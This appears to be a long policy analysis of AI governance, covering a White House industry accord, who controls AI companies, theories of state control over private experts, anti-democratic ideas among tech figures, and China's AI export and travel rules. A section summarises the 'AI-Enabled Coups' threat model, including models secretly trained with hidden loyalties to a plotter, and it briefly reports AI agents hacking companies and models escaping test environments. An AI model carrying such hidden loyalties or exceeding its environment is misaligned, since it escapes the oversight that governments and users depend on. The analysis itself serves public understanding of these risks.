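The accord responded more to domestic pressure than to China. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had hacked other companies, and an election was five weeks away. In a September poll, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing development would be good. Rivalry with China may explain why the accord was so mild. On the day he signed it, Trump described AI as a race with China that had no second place and promised never to stifle the technology. Axios' *How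 Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) had found the same reliance on voluntary cooperation in an executive order that spring.

### Who controls the companies

Research at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI now drives much of the progress in AI, whereas public money paid for most of the early work on nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* compares more than $109 billion in private American investment in AI in 2024 with about $3.3 billion in federal spending on nondefense AI research in fiscal 2025. The private figure is about 33 times as large, though it covers much more than research.

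The technology is also concentrated in a few countries. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips, and China had 15 percent. American organizations produced 40 of the notable models of 2024, Chinese organizations 15 and European ones three. Nearly 90 percent of that year's notable models came from industry, according to Stanford's AI Index. Comparable figures for individual companies are harder to find, but Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together receive more than 60 percent of the world's spending on rented computing. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent from these companies, so the two companies that did not sign the accord supply much of the computing its signers depend on.

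A few people often have the final say within these companies. Zuckerberg holds about 61 percent of the votes at Meta. Pichai runs Alphabet, Google's parent, but Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes. Musk controls SpaceX. But Huang owns less than 4 percent of Nvidia, so its other shareholders could outvote him.

OpenAI and Anthropic have more unusual arrangements. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint the board while holding about 26 percent of the shares. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. According to Fortune's description of the filing, a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own company stock. But the seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on almost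 everything else. They can give away most of their wealth without losing that vote, but they lose it if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended.

Public shareholders will therefore have almost no control over Anthropic. That may protect its safety work from investors who want faster profits, but it also means outsiders can do little if the founders' judgment is poor. The accord's fourth commitment is weakened by the same problem, because an independent committee of Meta's board would answer to directors whom Zuckerberg has the votes to replace.

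Formal control of a company does not always determine who runs it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, as it was entitled to do. The employees had no vote in the decision, but almost all of them then threatened to leave. The company could not function without them, and Altman was back within five days.

Segal expects such companies to become powers in their own right. They could set technical standards before governments do, or cut a weaker state off from their models during a dispute over taxes. Small countries can reasonably worry about this. The American government is in a much stronger position than most because it can restrict who uses a model or what its maker exports.

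### The trade-off between competence and control

A government that relies on private experts wants them to be highly skilled and to do as it wishes. But more skilled and independent experts are harder to control, and strict control tends to damage their independent expertise. In *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue that how governments handle this trade-off depends on two pressures. Fast technological change favors leaving private experts alone, while strong competition with another power favors hierarchy and state control. They tested whether the combination of these pressures predicts how the government acts, using American work on autonomous weapons since the 1990s.

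| Period | Technological change | Geopolitical competition | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Moderate | Moderate | Building capacity jointly with companies |
| 2000s to mid-2010s | Strong | Moderate | Soft regulation, with voluntary guidelines |
| Mid to late 2010s | Moderate | Strong | Building expertise inside the government |
| Early 2020s | Strong | Strong | Hard regulation, with binding rules and penalties |

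Dissatisfaction with each approach led to the next. In the 2000s the Army treated Boeing almost as a partner in its Future Combat Systems program, a plan for networks of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. The Army lacked the skilled staff to oversee the work and eventually canceled the program. The Pentagon later tried to build its own AI expertise but could not compete with private employers for talent.

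Johansen and Kruck also considered whether the party in power explains the changes. It explains them poorly, because soft regulation continued from George W. Bush into Barack Obama's first term, and the push for expertise inside government began under Obama and peaked under Trump. If they are right, rivalry makes democratic governments seek more control over companies no matter who is president.

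They classify technological change in the late 2010s as moderate, partly because the number of AI patents leveled off. This is debatable, because Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. If change in those years was rapid, the theory implies that hard regulation should have arrived several years earlier than it did.

Since 2025 both pressures have been strong, so the theory would still predict hard regulation. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of AI fits that prediction, because it was a contract term with severe penalties for refusing. The September accord looks like soft regulation, but it concerns the safety of commercial models, so it does not refute a study of autonomous weapons. It does suggest that a president under much the same pressures can be strict with one company and lenient with the industry. Rivalry may push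 a government toward control without determining whether it controls through rules or through a leader's discretion.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Rulers need people to carry out their orders, and this has often protected democracies. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, some soldiers were slow to act against parliament, citizens gathered outside, and 190 lawmakers got in and voted to lift the order. Martial law ended about six hours after he declared it.

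Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this protection. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group would no longer need to persuade those people. They think the group could come from a government, an AI company or both, and they describe three ways the danger could grow. A head of state could replace military and government staff who are loyal to the law with AI systems that obey him or her personally. An executive could secretly train a model to serve his or her own interests, and the model might pass that loyalty on to any successors it helped build. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use thousands of copies to plan strategy, develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks.

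Personalist leaders already try to replace independent officials with loyal ones, but loyal people can change their minds in a way that an AI system with a hidden loyalty might not. The combination of presidents and executives matters because the president has legal authority over the armed forces, the company has the technical ability to shape the models, and at present each would need the other's help.

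Current AI can write software and find weaknesses in computer systems, but it cannot replace an army. Holding a capital city takes physical force, and armies adopt new equipment slowly. This is a common objection to the argument made by Davidson and colleagues, but they are writing about much more capable systems, so it affects the timing more than the logic. A slower change would still give courts and legislatures more time to set limits.

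Several companies also build frontier models, so a group plotting with one company might face opponents using another's model. This protection lasts only while the companies' models are similarly capable. Davidson and colleagues fear that a company that automated its own research could pull far ahead, and its rivals' models would then offer little protection.

Secretly training a model to be loyal to a plotter may also be harder than it sounds. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all disclosed cases in which models went beyond their test environments. Developers therefore do not reliably get the behavior they intend, and a plotter could not be sure that a model would obey. But the same unreliability weakens the main remedy, training models to refuse to help with a coup.

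The strongest reason for doubt is that democratic backsliding has mostly been gradual. Davidson and colleagues include this slower route, in which AI would help a leader who is already removing checks on their power. In an established democracy, this seems more likely than a sudden seizure of power. AI could contribute without replacing any soldiers, for instance by doing work that officials had refused to do.

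The proposed safeguards would be useful in either case. Outside experts would test models for hidden loyalties, governments would prevent any one person from controlling military AI, and companies would share access to their best capabilities with several independent bodies. Sharing access could conflict with racing China, since each additional group with access is another possible source of leaks.

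### The case for direct talks

Defenders of dealing directly with executives can point out that legislation is slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. Those rules took effect only in August 2025. The White House accord went from a dinner conversation to a signed text in about a week. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety.

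The companies also know their models better than officials do, as Segal points out. A regulator who wrote detailed rules without their help might require useless tests and miss the real dangers. Because the field changes fast, the obvious people for officials to consult are those who can change a model's training within a month.

However, reaching an agreement quickly does not mean making models safer quickly. The companies took two months to set dates, and they have no date for finishing an audit. If officials do not understand the technology, they also cannot easily tell whether the terms they are offered are good, and in this case the person who drafted the terms runs one of the companies they cover. The Army had a similar problem with Boeing.

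The government can consult executives without letting them decide the rules. It can ask several companies the same questions, hire people who can judge the answers, and publish the proposed rule. It moved toward this in May 2026, when it agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). These agreements are also voluntary, but officials who run their own tests depend less on what the companies tell them.

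Direct talks are easiest to defend when a newly discovered danger cannot wait for legislation. They are much harder to defend for the chip payments, because there was no emergency and the government knew what it was selling. The accord falls between these two cases. Congress could write the accord's four commitments into law, with penalties and a date for the first audits, so that they no longer depend on who is president or which executives the president trusts.

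## How far do anti-democratic ideas among technology leaders shape policy?

The more AI policy depends on which executives and investors a president trusts, the more their political beliefs matter. A few writers close to the American technology industry have argued against democracy since the 2000s, and one of their readers, JD Vance, is now vice president. *Gil Durán Maps the Rise of the 'Nerd Reich'* (Hendrix, 2026) is a conversation with Durán, a journalist who argues in a bestselling book that Silicon Valley is waging war on democracy. *Trump White House Captured by Tech Oligarchs?!* (Legal AF, 2026) summarizes his strongest claims, which are that technology billionaires control key parts of the administration, made Vance vice president and plan to make him president.

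The writers whom critics group together disagree a good deal, including about how much government there should be.

### Writers who reject or doubt democracy

Curtis Yarvin, a software developer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug, wants to run the state like a company. In *Against political freedom* (2007), a post on his blog Unqualified Reservations, he proposed dividing ownership of a country into shares. Shareholders would elect a board, which would hire and fire the managers. Residents would be customers without a vote. Yarvin expected the state to treat them well because a pleasant, law-abiding country has higher property prices and so brings in more tax.

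Residents would keep what Yarvin calls personal freedom, such as the freedom to trade or to choose a doctor, but lose political freedom, meaning the freedom to act to influence the government. He thought such a state could let people write whatever they liked, because nothing they wrote could change its policy. But he excused Singapore's suppression of its opposition as self-defense.

Yarvin's plan, developed in *Patchwork* (2008), would break nations up into many small states run for profit. *Curtis Yarvin's Plot Against America* explains that a secret board could recall each state's chief executive. Cryptographic locks on the weapons would prevent a coup, so the constitution would depend on the locks working. The profit motive would protect only residents who add to the state's value, and someone too ill to work might not. The magazine Compact also objects that in a real business the corporation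 is sovereign, not its chief executive. A real chief executive who defies the board can also be taken to court, whereas Yarvin's would command the police.

The British philosopher Nick Land, who like Yarvin rejects democracy outright, took up Yarvin's plan in a 2012 essay, *The Dark Enlightenment*. Land argued that elected politicians hold office only briefly, so they have every reason to spend what they can before their opponents take over. In his view, voters reward this spending and society stops saving for the future. He summarized his alternative as "No voice, free exit", meaning that people who dislike their government should leave it, as customers leave a shop.

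Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and Palantir, wrote in *The Education of a Libertarian* (Cato Unbound, 2009) that he no longer believed "freedom and democracy are compatible". He largely used "freedom" to mean capitalism with little government, which he thought voters would never choose, partly because of the growth of welfare and women's suffrage. He hoped to escape politics through the internet, space travel and settlements at sea, but he did not propose a replacement for democracy. After readers objected, he added that no class of people should lose the vote, though he had little hope that voting would improve anything. He later returned to ordinary politics, speaking at the 2016 Republican convention and giving more than a million dollars to help elect Trump, according to *Peter Thiel and the Authoritarian-Libertarian Alliance for Trump* (Chait, 2016).

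The investor Balaji Srinivasan wants people to found new countries online. *On Network States*, a chapter of his book *The Network State*, describes a community that forms around a moral principle and a "recognized founder", then buys property in several countries and eventually seeks diplomatic recognition. He contrasts "51% democracy", in which a majority outvotes everyone else, with "100% democracy", in which every member chose to join and can leave. On this view, any form of government is legitimate if its members consent, so elections become optional.

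Consent of this kind means little unless members can leave easily. A network state could freeze a member's deposit and lock them out of its buildings, and someone who had bought a home there would have much to lose. Srinivasan concedes that the argument is weaker for a company as hard to avoid as Google, and most countries are harder to leave.

### Andreessen and Karp

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen objects mainly to regulation. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) lists authoritarianism and central planning among his enemies and wants liberal democracies to be technologically strong so that they don't lose to autocratic rivals. He also opposes "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology's backers should show it is safe before using it widely. He calls deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder". This view is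 compatible with supporting elections, but it gives little weight to voters who want AI companies to slow down.

Andreessen also names Land as one of his "patron saints", and *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* reports that he has called Land his favorite philosopher. But the idea he takes from Land in the manifesto is that markets and technology keep driving each other upward. His list of saints also includes the liberal economist Brad DeLong and Andy Warhol, so being on it is poor evidence that Andreessen shares someone's views on democracy.

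Thiel, who co-founded Palantir, once hoped technology would let people escape the state. Alex Karp, the company's chief executive, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska instead want engineers to serve it. Palantir's 22-point summary of their book, *The Technological Republic, in brief*, calls for universal national service and argues that democracies need military power built on software, because their adversaries will not pause to debate AI weapons. It also attacks "hollow pluralism" and describes some cultures as regressive. Palantir's post of the summary had 32 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026).

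A critical blog post that borrows the title, *The Technological Republic, in brief*, calls the points anti-democratic. They are nationalist, but they do not propose to weaken elections or courts, and they defend public debate about whether to go to war. Karp and Zamiska reject the present culture of Silicon Valley and American public life. The blog post is more convincing when it notes that Palantir would profit from rearmament.

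### Evidence of influence

Influence is easiest to establish when an official cites a writer and then does what that writer recommended. Financial ties and friendships show only that a writer or donor could get the official to listen, and shared phrases are even weaker evidence.

Vance comes closest to meeting this standard. In a 2021 podcast interview, he mentioned Yarvin and advised Trump, if he returned to office, to fire every midlevel bureaucrat, replace them with "our people" and defy any courts that objected. Yarvin had been promoting the slogan "Retire All Government Employees" since 2012. *Where J.D. Vance Gets His Weird, Terrifying Techno-Authoritarian Ideas* (Duran, 2024) and *Der neue Reaktionär* (Deutschlandfunk, 2025) both describe Yarvin as an influence on Vance, and Vance's own remarks support this. But Vance has also praised Catholic "postliberal" thinkers, who want the state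 to restrain markets. At a 2025 event hosted by Andreessen's firm, he said he belonged to both the populist and the techno-optimist "tribes".

The policy that most resembles Yarvin's slogan is the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE. Under Elon Musk in 2025, it pushed tens of thousands of federal employees out of their jobs and dismantled the foreign aid agency USAID. China Heritage's *Contra Trump* cites a Washington Post article from that May, whose headline said that Yarvin had helped inspire DOGE and now scorned it. But DOGE had other inspirations, and it might have looked much the same if Yarvin had never written anything. Trump had signed an order in 2020 to make many civil servants easier to fire, and conservative lawyers had argued since the 1980s for full presidential control of the executive branch. Musk had also cut most of Twitter's staff in 2022, and the resignation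 offer sent to federal workers reused the subject line of his email to Twitter employees.

Yarvin does not think anyone has carried out his plan. Yarvin (2026), in *The midterm postmortem*, written as Republicans lost Congress, describes the president as "quite firmly chained" and calls governing by executive order counterproductive, though he makes an exception for the cuts to USAID. Beauchamp (2026), in *The unbearable emptiness of Curtis Yarvin*, replies that presidential power has been expanding for thirty years and that Congress has barely resisted Trump. Yarvin's disappointment is also weak evidence that he had no influence, since any elected president will look feeble to someone who wants a monarch. Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out* makes a better case that practice differs from Yarvin's theory, arguing that Trump's movement, driven by popular anger, is what the early Yarvin feared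 most from democracy.

Thiel's influence is mostly through people and money. The Plot Against America, an anonymous campaign site that tracks technology billionaires, reports that he once employed both Vance and Michael Kratsios, now a White House technology adviser, and gave $15 million to support Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. The money probably helped Vance win, but so did Trump's endorsement, and it was Trump who chose him as a running mate. Thiel also gave seed money to Yarvin's software company, according to The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin’s Cranky Yearnings*. An investor can back a company without sharing its founder's politics, so the investment shows little more than that the two men knew each other. Jim O'Neill, who had served on the board of an institute for settlements at sea, became deputy health secretary in 2025, but that job does not involve such settlements.

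Srinivasan has had less success in Washington. Thiel recommended him to run the Food and Drug Administration, according to the same campaign site, but Trump chose someone else in 2017. The closest match to his ideas is Trump's 2023 campaign proposal for up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land. Supporters of such cities, including people from Próspera, a privately run zone in Honduras, said in 2025 that they had discussed legislation with administration officials. A city on federal land would still be subject to Congress and the federal courts. Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner at a16z, discussed network states on Srinivasan's podcast in January 2026, according to the firm, which shows that the idea interests investors but not that it interests officials.

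Andreessen, who accepts democracy, has the clearest influence on policy. Two former partners at his firm joined the administration, Sriram Krishnan as a White House adviser on AI and Scott Kupor as head of the federal personnel office. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) names Andreessen among the first thirteen members of the president's science council, alongside Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Oracle's Larry Ellison. The council only gives advice. But while people from his firm were in government, the administration promised fewer AI rules and campaigned against state AI laws, both close to what Andreessen had asked for.

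The administration has also done much that these writers should oppose. It bought a tenth of Intel, took a veto over decisions at US Steel and imposed broad tariffs. Andreessen condemns central planning in his manifesto, and Thiel complains in his essay that the response to the 2008 financial crisis brought "way more government". Their ideas therefore probably do not control economic policy.

### What technology entrepreneurs believe

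A few famous writers may not represent their industry. In 2017 the political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra and the journalist Gregory Ferenstein surveyed more than 600 founders and chief executives of American technology companies and compared their answers with those of campaign donors and the general public. They published the results in 2019 as *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*. Most of the entrepreneurs supported Democrats. They favored redistribution through taxes, liberal social policies and open trade, but they were much more skeptical of regulating business than other Democrats were. This combination was rare among other wealthy donors.

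The researchers also surveyed students at an elite university and found that computer science majors already leaned toward the entrepreneurs' views more than biology majors did. The dislike of regulation therefore seems to be partly a sincere belief that people hold before they enter the industry, and it looks much more like Andreessen's position than Yarvin's.

The survey dates from 2017, however, and asked mainly about policy. It doesn't show how many founders would accept a president who ignored the courts, or how many have since changed their minds. Public endorsements from the 2024 election suggest that the industry was still divided. Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump and other Republicans, while more than a hundred venture capitalists pledged to support Kamala Harris. When one donor can spend that much, a survey of founders is better evidence of the industry's beliefs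 than of its influence in Washington.

### Ideology or commercial interest?

Most policies that match these ideas also make money for the people who hold them. AI investors gain from weak regulation, and Palantir gains when the military buys more software. When Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump in July 2024, they gave business reasons, including a proposed tax on unrealized investment gains and the Biden administration's treatment of cryptocurrency and AI. A year later their firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million to support candidates of either party who oppose strict AI laws. Their willingness to fund Democrats suggests a commercial motive rather than an aim to end democracy.

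The science council fits this explanation too. The American Institute of Physics reported that in March 2026 the council had only one university scientist, the physicist John Martinis, and that most of the other members were executives or investors. The institute considered this a striking departure from earlier councils. The White House said it would add more members. Many of these executives have never written against democracy, and OpenAI, whose chief executive is not on the council, asked the government for much the same light regulation.

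Commercial interest explains DOGE less well. Some of the agencies that lost staff regulated Musk's companies, but USAID did not, and closing it earned technology investors very little. Hostility to the civil service is a better explanation, whether it came from Yarvin or from older conservative arguments. Trump's own views on immigration are enough to explain the $100,000 fee he imposed in September 2025 on new visas for skilled workers. Technology companies rely heavily on these visas, so commercial interest can't explain the fee, and neither can the ideas of writers such as Yarvin.

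Rivalry with China did not produce the case against democracy either. Yarvin and Thiel were writing a decade or so before China published its AI plan, and their complaints were about voters and taxes at home. Rivalry has mostly helped the writers who accept democracy, because officials can present fewer rules and more military software as ways to compete. For instance, Fortune reported that Trump's order creating the science council cited "global competitors" and called American technological dominance a national security imperative. Yarvin has also started to mention China, warning in his November essay of an American future dominated by China, but his remedy is to destroy the Democratic Party as a political force.

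## Is China becoming more like its rivals?

Private companies build most of China's leading AI models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, still controls. Alibaba funds its Qwen models largely from online shopping and cloud computing. Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax began as start-ups, and the last two listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. This industry looks more like America's than like anything in the Soviet Union, so perhaps China is also moving toward its rivals.

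### Money, chips and users

DeepSeek took no outside investment until 2026. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026) reports that the company's first round raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion), including roughly 20 billion from Liang himself. Tencent invested about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, and China's national AI investment fund also took part.

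A second funding round followed within months. It valued DeepSeek at about 615.5 billion yuan ($92 billion) and brought in two state-owned companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. Their holdings are small. The second-round investors together own 17.3 percent of DeepSeek through a partnership, and China Mobile supplied about 7.7 percent of their money, so it owns roughly 1.3 percent of the company.

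In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the China analyst Dan Wang puts American labs six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. He estimates that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China and thinks this gap is widening. American export controls keep the best chips out of China, and Beijing wants Chinese labs to buy domestic chips, which are still much worse. Chinese labs partly make up for this with more efficient methods and with distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

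Chinese models nevertheless have many users. *Why China Will Rule AI* (Gardels, 2026) quotes an article in which China's minister of state security counted more than 500 million people using AI products in the country in June 2026. Abroad, the usual measure is downloads. Longpre and colleagues, in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 percent of recent downloads from Hugging Face, the main online library of open models, slightly more than American developers did. But people can download a model without using it, and the count excludes the closed services through which the largest American labs sell most of their AI.

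Chinese developers get these downloads because they publish the weights of many of their best models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) gives several reasons why they do. A company with few chips struggles to serve many users while training its next model, but open weights let customers run the current one on their own machines. Open release also attracts investors and engineers, and people who build on Qwen may go on to buy Alibaba's cloud services. The government benefits too, because cheap open models undercut American companies' prices.

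American chip controls may therefore have made Chinese companies more open than their American competitors. This effect of rivalry is hardly political, since the companies are sharing a product because they lack the means to sell it in other ways. Official support for openness also has limits. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" but also for "security and controllability", and Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

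### The party's hold on private firms

Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai call the Chinese system "party-state capitalism". The Communist Party uses the economy to protect its own rule as well as to produce growth, and it expects loyalty from both state-owned and private companies.

The Chinese Communist Party can influence companies in several ways. Its constitution requires a party cell in any firm where at least three party members work, although many cells do little more than hold study sessions. A golden share gives the state a formal say in a firm's decisions. In 2021, for example, a fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to name one of its three directors.

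Regulators also control what AI systems produce and where data goes. Under rules from 2023, public chatbots must uphold "core socialist values", and developers must register services that could sway public opinion and have their security assessed. Webster notes that developers build some of the censorship into a model's weights, so foreigners who download the model get that censorship too. In September 2026 the regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing users' queries to Anthropic's Claude, according to a Gizmodo report cited in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

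Officials can also punish a company without using any of these arrangements. In October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticized financial regulators in a speech. Within days they stopped what would have been the largest stock market listing ever, that of Alibaba's payments affiliate, Ant Group. The following April, the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that the leaders of DeepSeek, Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi can never forget that the state could do the same to them.

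### What the algorithm registry controls

Since March 2022, China's internet regulator has kept a registry of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Platforms must file key details and a self-assessment, and update both whenever they change the system. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that the registry, though it looks like central control, documents a struggle over how many mistakes the regime can tolerate.

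The argument applies to any system that predicts who is dangerous. Suppose that ten people in a city of a million are real threats to the regime, and that software classifies 99 percent of people correctly. It will probably flag all ten, along with about 10,000 innocent people, so only one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. Officials can make the software less sensitive, but will then miss some of the ten. Better software helps less than one might expect, because citizens change their behavior to avoid being flagged and local officials adjust figures to please their superiors.

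Anastasopoulos and Lian think this leads governments to tighten control until people protest and then loosen it abruptly. Their main example is the health code, a phone-based pass that officials used to control where people could go during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2022 officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from traveling to a protest. Demonstrations against the lockdowns spread across the country that November, and the government dropped most restrictions in December. The police also detained some protesters, so the party kept its political control even as it relaxed its health rules.

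This is a good argument against the idea that AI can pick out unknown dissidents, but it doesn't show that the registry is weak. Anastasopoulos and Lian don't use the filings, and the health code was a pandemic measure that the government also had economic reasons to abandon. Many of the regulator's aims don't depend on finding rare individuals. If it wants platforms to bury a topic, it can accept thousands of wrongly deleted posts. Officials can see from the registry which company runs which system, and they can review a system when it has a major update. The registry probably gives them more control over companies than over citizens, though they depend on companies to describe their own systems honestly.

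### Unrest, police contracts and innovation

The Chinese state is a major customer for facial recognition technology as well as its regulator. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman examined how this affects the industry. They combined data on 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, almost three million government contracts, and software registered by AI companies.

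Local governments bought more facial recognition technology and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area. Economists studying these purchases could not directly measure whether they reduced protest, so they looked at kinds of weather that make protests more likely. The weather had a weaker effect on protest in places that had already bought more facial recognition technology.

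The companies benefited too. In the two years after winning a government contract, they produced about 49 percent more software products than before. The increase included both commercial and government products, and the companies became more likely to export. Companies without contracts showed no detectable losses.

The evidence on purchases is stronger than the evidence on protest, because the places that bought the most cameras may have differed in other ways that affected how people responded to the weather. Carrozza and colleagues observe that recorded dissent has continued to rise in China. This does not contradict the study, since unrest can grow nationally while growing less in heavily monitored places.

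The results may not apply to language models. Police forces buy a lot of facial recognition, and their video can help a company train its software, but DeepSeek and Moonshot mostly serve businesses and the public. The study still weakens the hope, which Galbraith shared, that advanced industry would make an autocracy freer, because the facial recognition industry helped the autocracy control its people and grew as a result.

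### Encouragement and new limits since 2025

In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek's R1 model had surprised the world, Xi met the heads of leading private companies in Beijing. Liang and Ma both attended, and Ma's presence suggested that the campaign against technology companies was over. A law to promote the private economy took effect that May. It promises private firms equal access to markets and finance and forbids officials to impose fines without a legal basis. It also affirms the leadership of the Communist Party.

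DeepSeek's success and a new round of American tariffs probably made Xi keener to have entrepreneurs on his side. But the economy was weak, and Xi had held a similar meeting in 2018 when growth was slowing, so the party may court entrepreneurs whenever it needs private investment.

The Chinese government has limited foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies since early 2026, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized by InternetUA. By September the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to go abroad, even for short trips. Officials had become more worried about losing talent after Meta bought Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, for $2 billion. They eventually made Meta undo the purchase.

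New rules that month also allowed exit bans on citizens whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Pandey's *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans* adds that the bans cover people who violate technology export rules.

The government has been more cautious about restricting the models. In July officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limits on foreign access to the most advanced ones, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On October 16 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a license (商务部, 2026). They invited comments until November 15 but required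 exporters to register immediately, even for deals already under way.

*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, the draft limits would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, those with more than 2 trillion parameters and those among the ten most capable in the world. Companies could not export models trained on the most sensitive "core data" at all. The Xinhua report *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) explains that installing a restricted model for a customer abroad would count as an export, but selling access over the internet would not.

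Developers who publish their weights would get a license almost automatically, and the rules would not cover technology that is already public. By late October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission to release models openly and license them abroad. MiniMax's registration covers some models it has not yet released, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026).

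In her Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing still allows open release but is making clear that it could end it. Webster had already pointed out in August that Beijing had this power, so the new element in the draft is a regular procedure. Some companies welcome that. One start-up founder told Cailian Press (财联社) that smaller firms used to have to guess where the limits were. Lawyers who took part in the consultations said that the ministries had changed some of the AI controls after the first draft and had met many of the companies' concerns. Private firms therefore have some influence over Chinese policy, at least when they raise objections out of public view.

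Rivalry with the United States probably explains some of the limits on AI exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the hacking abilities of American models such as Anthropic's Mythos have worried Beijing. But 17 of the 40 technologies in the draft concern solar panels and biomedicine, and the ministries have revised the list repeatedly since 2001. Chinese analysts quoted in the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) offer the simpler explanation that China used to import most of its advanced technology and now has some of its own to protect.

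### Business freedom without political opening

An autocracy can delegate many economic decisions, such as what to make and whom to hire, without a political opening, which would give citizens ways to limit or remove their rulers. It can also take back the decisions it has delegated.

Wan Runnan's career shows the difference. In 1984 Wan and other entrepreneurs founded China's first private computer company, which soon overtook the state's efforts to develop software for Chinese characters (Bequelin, *Shooting the Suns*, 2026). Wan supported the democracy protests of 1989 and had to flee the country after the army crushed them, but the private computer industry kept growing.

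Bequelin argues that personal freedom in China expanded greatly along with the private economy, but that the authorities kept strict control of the media, universities and online speech and never allowed independent organizing. Power at the top has since become more concentrated. In 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, and Xi is now in his third term. China is still a closed autocracy by Lührmann and colleagues' definition, and neither the private economy law nor the success of DeepSeek has brought voting rights or independent courts. China has partly developed the mixed economy that Tinbergen expected, but not the democracy that was supposed to accompany it.

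### Chinese and American tools compared

The size of a government's shareholding is a poor measure of its control over a company. It would make Washington look more interventionist than Beijing, because the American government owns about a tenth of Intel, while state-owned China Mobile owns little more than 1 percent of DeepSeek. But China's ruling party also directs the regulators, the largest banks and the courts that DeepSeek has to deal with. The American government can put pressure on Intel too, though Intel can turn to Congress, the press or a judge for help.

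Both governments hold vetoes that cost them little. Washington's golden share in US Steel covers matters such as closing plants. But hundreds of millions of people get their news through ByteDance's apps, so a state-appointed director there is a greater threat to free expression. The two governments' powers over foreign takeovers are more alike. Washington made a Chinese company sell the dating app Grindr in 2020, before Beijing made Meta give up Manus.

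The closest resemblance is in export permission, and China seems to have done much of the copying. Biden's diffusion rule, which capped chip exports, also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations and exempted open ones. The Chinese draft uses the same number and is also lenient toward open models. The number may have been chosen for convenience, but in an interview published as 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry acknowledged that it had drawn on international practice. The Chinese approach is milder in some respects. The ministries asked for public comments, which American law does not require for export controls, and they did not restrict online access, whereas Washington's June restrictions on Anthropic's models covered it.

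Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, describes both governments as increasing their control over frontier AI. If they are converging here, it is because both are adding controls, and China does not become more democratic by adopting its own version of an American rule.

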